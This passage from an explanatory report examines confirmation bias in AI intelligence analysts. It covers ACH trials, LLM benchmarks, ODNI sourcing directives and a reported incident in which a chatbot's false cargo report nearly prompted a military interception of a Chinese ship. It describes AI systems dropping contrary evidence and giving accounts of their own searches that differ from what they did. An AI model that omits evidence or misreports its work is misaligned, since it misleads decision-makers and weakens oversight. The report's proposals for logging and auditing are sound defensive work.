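| Took account of how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Scored the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
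| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

36% of the trained analysts and 33% of the untrained ones chose correctly. With groups this small, the true difference could be more than 20 points in either direction. The other rows help explain why the method might fail to improve accuracy. Training made analysts pay more attention to diagnosticity but less to the population shares, which mattered a great deal here, and it made their scoring less consistent.

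### Why the record is mixed

Some trials measured bias and others measured accuracy, and a method can reduce bias without improving accuracy. Participants sometimes showed no bias to begin with. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), participants preferred questions that might clear the suspect whether or not they used ACH. In earlier trials, some people in the comparison groups already knew ACH and may have used it. All the trials had small samples.

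Defenders can also say that hardly anyone in the trials used the method properly. Of the 25 trained analysts in Dhami and colleagues' study, only five relied on inconsistent evidence alone, as ACH requires, while 19 added up evidence on both sides. Even the British defence ministry teaches a different version in its handbook, in which analysts score how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis and add up the scores. This defence has some merit, but the analysts who broke the rule may have been right to, because ignoring supporting evidence throws away information, and a full trial of the official method might find that it performs worse.

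Another defence is that real intelligence problems are nothing like a puzzle about tribes. Dhami and colleagues agree but argue that real problems are harder, with missing, ambiguous and deceptive evidence, so a method that fails on a neat puzzle is unlikely to do better on them. That doesn't quite follow, since a matrix may be most useful when there is too much evidence to keep in mind at once. The *Iowa* task, with 60 items, is closer to that situation and still showed no clear benefit for experienced analysts.

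Heuer suggested that ACH helps teams by showing them clearly where they disagree. Dhami and colleagues cite a study in which nine three-person groups all used a shared version of ACH. Every group showed confirmation bias, though it was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. The best remaining defence of ACH is that the matrix lets a reader see which evidence the analyst considered and challenge a single cell, even if filling in the matrix did not make the analyst more accurate.

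A simpler procedure did improve analysts' accuracy. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, took the probabilities from the same experiment, adjusted each person's figures to make them logically coherent, and averaged them across analysts. The average error fell by 61%. An operator can do the same with repeated runs of an AI analyst at little cost. However, averaging removes errors that vary from run to run, but not an error that a loaded question causes in every run.

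### Models that use ACH, and tools built for contrary evidence

Software can make a language model complete every step of ACH, which answers the complaint that nobody follows the method. Whether this improves the analysis depends on the model. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed the conclusions from 988 research papers, accident reports, company filings and similar documents, then had 15 models propose hypotheses worth investigating. The models answered directly in one condition, and in the other they could choose from 12 structured techniques, including ACH, brainstorming and building a timeline. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and the resulting ratings agreed closely with experts' rankings.

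The techniques raised the rating of Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, by 88 points and lowered that of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, by nearly 60. Without the techniques, the models' ratings spanned about 365 points. A model's strength did not predict whether it would gain. The techniques did harm partly by causing models to drop candidate hypotheses between steps, a serious fault in a method meant to preserve alternatives. The benchmark rates the hypotheses a model proposes, not its conclusion, and the models chose their own mix of techniques, so the results cannot isolate the effect of ACH.

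Tools that help people look for contrary evidence have been proposed for longer than they have been tested. Shea (2021), in *Breaking Past AI's Confirmation Bias*, a paper in MITRE's *Intelligence After Next* series, noted that analysts often skip ACH on short tasks because it takes too long. Shea suggested search tools that respond to a query with a list of related terms instead of documents, so that analysts discover new things to search for. A tool trained on weapons reporting would connect "mustard" with gas rather than ketchup. Shea also wanted software to search for evidence on every step of a written argument, including the steps that would disprove it. The paper reports no trial and concedes that grouping documents by topic cannot reveal anything outside the documents returned by the first queries.

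*GroundWork* (2026) puts a similar idea into practice. In its intelligence example, an analyst writes two competing five-year judgements and checks both against the same collection of documents. The paper evaluates the method through worked scenarios and experts' comments, so the method's effect on accuracy is unknown. IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, has funded the REASON programme to develop software that points out further relevant evidence and weaknesses in the argument of an analyst's draft. Such a tool starts from a finished line of reasoning. It could catch an omitted inspection report only by running its own searches, which need the same checks as the analyst's.

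### Choosing a remedy by the stage at fault

A contrary document affects the conclusion only if the analyst surfaces it, opens it and gives it weight, so

chance that it counts = chance of surfacing × chance of opening once surfaced × chance of weighing it properly once opened.

In an invented example, the chances of surfacing, opening and weighing plant K's waste-water results are 80%, 90% and 80% with the neutral question, which multiply to 58%. With the affirming question they are 30%, 80% and 70%, which multiply to 17%. Restoring only the surfacing rate would raise the total to 45%. Restoring only the opening rate or only the weighing rate would raise it to 19%. The first stage to fix should be the one whose rate has fallen by the largest proportion, with whichever remedy for that stage needs the fewest resources.

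| Stage with the largest loss | Remedy to try first | If that fails | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surfacing, because the queries assume the answer | An instruction to search for what the rival hypothesis predicts | A separate search from the rival hypothesis, enforced by software | Tests with several models, with gains that vary by model |
| Surfacing, although the queries are suitable | A different search tool or a longer result list | Reading the whole file, if it is small | Prompts and retraining do not address this fault |
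| Opening | Software that requires the analyst to open documents from both searches | Longer snippets or a different model | Little direct evidence |
| Weighing, because the analyst does not see what a finding implies | A matrix with the probability of each finding under each hypothesis | Estimates from a human expert | Strong results on simulated organisms, none on intelligence files |
| Weighing, because the question's wording sways the analyst | Having the model weigh the documents in answer to the neutral question | A different model, retraining or MoLaCE | Gains on small models without document search |
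| Reporting | A matrix attached to the report, with a row for every relevant document opened | A person who compares the log with the report | No trial of its effect on omissions |

Retraining and MoLaCE come last because they take the most work to set up and have the least evidence that they help with this kind of work. They make sense mainly for an office that runs its own open model on many questions. After any change, the operator should rerun the paired test, including its questions with sound premises, because a system pushed to find fault may start disputing true claims.

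## Review and record-keeping in intelligence agencies

After an office repairs its AI analyst, someone has to keep records and have another person review them so that the office notices if the fault returns. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American agencies, publishes the main rules on sourcing and review. It wrote the most important ones in 2015, before any agency had an AI analyst, and they cover the finished report much more closely than the search behind it.

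### How American agencies use AI

The agencies have disclosed little about how their systems search. According to Keenan's *Benefits and Risks of CIA Moving to AI-Assisted Intelligence Analysis*, CIA leaders have announced that AI assistants in the agency's analytic software will help draft judgements, test conclusions and sort data for people to review. Developments Today's *The CIA is describing a future of hybrid human-AI intelligence work* adds that the agency talks of AI "coworkers" and "teams of AI agents", and has already produced a report with AI's help. Both accounts are second-hand. Testing a conclusion could mean searching for evidence against the draft, or only checking the draft's reasoning, which would miss anything the first search had lost.

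The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, now requires AI skills across its workforce. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, one of its senior officers, has outlined uses for AI agents in intelligence work (ExecutiveGov, 2026). In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy that aims to give three million military and civilian staff direct access to leading AI models at every classification level. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, which retells a CNN investigation, adds that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards.

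AI platforms are beginning to let policymakers explore intelligence themselves instead of receiving a finished product, according to an article on The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site. Pillar argued that officials influenced the prewar intelligence work on Iraq mainly by choosing the questions. An official who types "Why is plant K producing nerve-agent precursors?" into such a platform also chooses the question, but bypasses the analyst who might have challenged it.

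### What the directives require

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Directive 203, 2015) applies to every analytic report the agencies produce. The director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to the official web page *IC Analytic Standards*. Analysts "must consider alternative perspectives and contrary information", though most of the detailed rules use the weaker word "should". ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206, 2015) contains the companion rules on citation. The table lists the main duties alongside what can still go wrong in an AI analyst's search.

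| Subject | Duty | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary information | The report should acknowledge significant contrary information that affects its judgements | The human analyst never learns of a contrary document that the AI missed or dropped |
| Alternatives | The report should identify and assess plausible rival hypotheses | The report discusses the pesticide hypothesis, but nobody has searched for evidence of it |
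| Assumptions | The report should state any assumption that its argument hinges on, and what follows if the assumption is wrong | The question contains a presupposition that the writer has not noticed |
| Sources | The report must cite each source that a judgement, alternative view or confidence level depends on | The search retrieved contrary documents that had no influence on any of these |

Directive 203 also requires analysts to draw on all relevant information available, which would include an inspection report that the search missed. But a reviewer cannot tell whether the analyst met this duty without knowing what the search covered, and neither directive requires anyone to record that.

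The standards do require writers to state their conclusions clearly. Directive 203 assigns probability ranges to words such as "likely" (55% to 80%). In the five-document example, the full evidence on plant K gives a probability of 47%, which the report would have to call a "roughly even chance". Without the two contrary documents, the probability is 89%, and a report that called it "very likely" would also be using the scale correctly.

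Directive 206 discourages long lists of sources. It allows optional references for background reading, but forbids writers to include them solely to show how widely they searched. The rule is reasonable for busy readers, and it applies only to the report, so an agency can still keep a complete search log elsewhere.

The directive's rule on short-lived sources requires an agency to keep a copy, for at least a year, of any source cited in a report that the agency does not store systematically, such as the transcript of a chat session. This would seem to cover a cited conversation with a chatbot. However, the directive also tells writers to cite the most original source, so an analyst who follows that advice will cite the document that the chatbot summarised and will have no duty under this rule to keep the conversation.

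In December 2024, ODNI issued a standard for citing public and commercial data, including services that use AI, Federal News Network reported. According to Pangea Research, the standard contains the first citation requirements for AI tools. Because it concerns open sources, it may not apply to a system that searches an agency's own secret reporting. Citations also cover only the material that the writer used.

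ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, comes closer to addressing the search itself. Agency staff remain accountable for analysis they derive from AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject what it produces. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy prevents it. They must also keep data traceable between an AI system's inputs and its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". An agency could read that as requiring it to keep the whole search log, or only to trace each claim back to a document. On the second reading, it would not have to record documents that contributed to no claim.

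Directive 505 leaves analytic bias to Directive 203, which has no rule on AI searches. Directive 505 also exempts free public chatbots from nearly all its requirements, provided the agency has not modified them and uses them lawfully on the same terms as everyone else. But it requires agencies to audit their AI periodically for performance and for compliance with the relevant guidance. An agency that wanted to measure omission rates could do so as part of these audits, without waiting for a new rule.

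Existing reviews alone are unlikely to catch an omission. Every agency must evaluate a selection of its reports against the analytic standards, and ODNI does the same across agencies. An evaluator who has only the report is unlikely to notice missing contrary evidence without already knowing about it. ODNI also has an ombuds, an independent official who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure, but an analyst who doesn't know that the AI left something out has no reason to complain.

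### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an incident in the spring, during the war with Iran. A report had circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were planning to board it, and the other two said military planes were already in the air.

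Before the operation began, the military learned that the report came from an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the ship's cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Accounts differ slightly on the analyst's role. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) says that an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked the chatbot to examine the ship's manifest, while The Jerusalem Post says that a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. The same person may have done both.

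Public accounts do not establish that this was selective retrieval, because they do not show whether the chatbot, or anyone using it, retrieved contrary evidence and then dropped it. The chatbot may have misread a single line of the manifest with no other evidence to consult, in which case it omitted nothing. It may equally have answered a question that presupposed a nuclear cargo, or passed over a record that identified the goods. The result would look the same from outside, but a reviewer could use these records to tell the explanations apart.

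| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The analyst's exact words to the chatbot, including earlier messages | Whether the question presupposed a nuclear cargo |
| The manifest and everything else the chatbot could consult, such as web pages or intercepted messages | Whether any of it pointed to an ordinary cargo |
| Every query, result list and opened document | Whether the chatbot surfaced and opened that evidence |
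| The chatbot's full answer, every later draft and the report that circulated | Whether the chatbot mentioned a doubt that a person, or an AI tool used for formatting, then removed |
| The model's version and settings | Whether the error recurs when someone repeats the question, and whether it fades with a neutral one |

The directives may not have required anyone to keep these records. They apply to the intelligence agencies, which may not include a special operations command, and Directive 206 covers only the types of report that agencies have put on an official list.

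In another case, The Decoder reports, the US military used AI to pick thousands of targets and missed a note marking one of them as a school. Investigators would need a log to tell whether the software failed to surface the note or a person failed to act on it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Requiring a person to check the AI's work achieves little if the agency no longer employs enough people who know how to do so.

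### The argument over speed

CIA Director John Ratcliffe has argued for adopting AI quickly, saying "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). Other officials told CNN that AI speeds up battlefield decisions and that the United States must not fall behind China.

Ratcliffe is right that no risk-free option exists. The agencies lost contrary evidence about Iraq in 2002 without AI. An AI analyst also has an advantage over a human one because an operator can run paired tests on it. An agency that adopted AI and ran such tests might know more about its own biases than it ever has.

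Two articles in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's professional journal, are relevant to the risks of moving fast. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior naval intelligence analyst, argues that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility can gradually make it harder for analysts to understand a subject deeply or withhold judgement. This effect is unintended and rarely produces an immediate error. He wants analysts to allow for these "selection effects" and choose their analytic posture explicitly, so that agencies can prevent failures before they spread. Edmondson is concerned with habits of judgement, a broader problem than the loss of documents, but a tidy report with one side's evidence missing is a good example of what he fears.

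His point about errors is the most serious difficulty for Ratcliffe's promise to correct course, because an agency can correct only the errors it notices. The mistake about the Chinese ship came to light after the military had begun to act on it. If the chatbot had wrongly identified real nuclear components as machine parts, no planes would have taken off and there would probably have been no investigation. An agency that learns only from mistakes that prompt a visible response will therefore learn mostly about false alarms.

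*ai and expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, starts from the idea that intelligence is delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on another country's deliberations or watch its missiles, so he or she relies on an intelligence service to observe and interpret them. When the service gives the search to an AI analyst, it delegates part of that work again. A policymaker can ask a human analyst what he or she looked for, but an analyst who has only the AI's report doesn't know what the AI looked for. Asking the AI is a poor substitute for reading the log, since Schuster and colleagues found that models' stated trust in sources sometimes contradicted their actual choices.

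Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the same journal in June, counts weighing rival interpretations and bringing out dissent among an analyst's central tasks. She also argues that AI cannot think, noting that a language model answers no when asked whether it can reason. That answer is weak evidence, for the same reason that a model's account of its own search is. The case for keeping records doesn't depend on whether AI can think, because a system that reasons well can still fail to retrieve a document.

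### A review scheme

The software around the AI analyst should write the log, since a log written by the model could have the same gaps as its report. Besides the records listed for the ship, the agency needs the text of each retrieved document and a fixed list of what the collection held that day. Without that list, nobody can draw an elusion sample later. Under Directive 206, agencies must keep source information for estimates with a stated period of validity for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. Search logs and these records could sensibly follow the same rule, with a minimum of one year.

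Another article on The Cipher Brief goes further and suggests making an auditable log the main product, because the finished document omits the alternatives an analyst considered. Reviewers would welcome such a log, but few policymakers will read it. They could instead read three sentences in the source summary statement, which Directive 206 already encourages and which should mention conflicting sources. For plant K, it might read: "The search retrieved 30 supporting and 10 contrary documents. This report cites 11 and 1. A sample suggests that the search missed about 30 further contrary documents." An official who reads this will probably ask for the report to be redone.

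Labelling takes at least two people besides the analyst who asked the question. A subject expert first writes down what each hypothesis predicts. Someone from another team, who has not seen the report, then makes the final decision on the labels that a different AI model has proposed. The original analyst may know that a contrary document comes from a discredited source, so he or she should be able to contest the result, but only after the labels are final.

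The full audit takes too long to run on every report, so the agency has to choose which reports to audit in full. At five minutes per document, labelling plant K's 40 retrieved documents and a sample of 60 others would take more than eight hours, and someone would still have to compare them with the report.

| Type of report | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Could lead to force or another step that is hard to undo | Short check, and the full audit if time allows | Full audit within 30 days if it did not happen before |
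| Major judgement, such as a national estimate | Full audit | New audit if a key source proves unreliable |
| Routine report | Automatic check that the log is complete | Full audit of ten chosen at random each quarter |

Auditing ten randomly selected reports a quarter, each about the size of the plant K example, is roughly enough to detect a mild preference for supporting documents. It is unlikely to catch a particular bad report, because if the agency issues 500 routine reports in a quarter, each has a 2% chance of selection. The agency should use random audits to monitor the system and add paired tests whenever it changes the model or the search tool.

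In the short check, one person reads the original document behind the central claim, another runs a new search starting from the rival hypothesis, and a third reads whatever the AI opened but did not cite. In the ship's case, having a cargo expert read the manifest might have been enough.

Commanders will sometimes object that they cannot wait for the check. Suppose it takes two hours, 5% of such reports are false, and the check catches half of those. It then prevents a mistaken operation 2.5% of the time and delays a justified one 95% of the time. The check is worth doing if boarding the wrong ship is more than 38 times as bad as reaching the right one two hours late (0.95/0.025). It is clearly worth doing for a Chinese ship that would still be at sea in two hours. It may not be for a missile launcher that may move in ten minutes, and the report should then go out with a plain warning that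 nobody has checked it. Directive 206 already lets agencies issue urgent reports without full sourcing if they reissue them with full sourcing within 30 days. The audit can use the same deadline, though by then it can only help prevent later mistakes.

Secrecy is harder to work around. The labeller needs clearance for every document in the sample, and in a small programme the only people with that clearance may be those who wrote the report. The log is sensitive too, because it reveals what the agency wanted to know and which sources it has. Under Directive 505, if an AI system might reveal secret data it has seen, its output normally takes the highest classification of any of that data, so very few people may be able to read a log from a system with broad access. A cleared labeller could work inside the programme and release only the counts, if those are safe to share. If an outside reviewer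 learns that a search retrieved ten contrary documents and the report cited one, the reviewer can demand an explanation without seeing any of the documents.

The AI analyst has to respect the same access barriers as human analysts. If plant K's waste-water results sit in a programme it cannot search, an elusion sample of the collection it can search will not reveal them. Before the Iraq war, analysts at several agencies never received the messages that cast doubt on Curveball. Someone with wider access has to check whether relevant reporting exists elsewhere. If the details must stay secret, the report should at least warn that the search did not cover everything the government holds.
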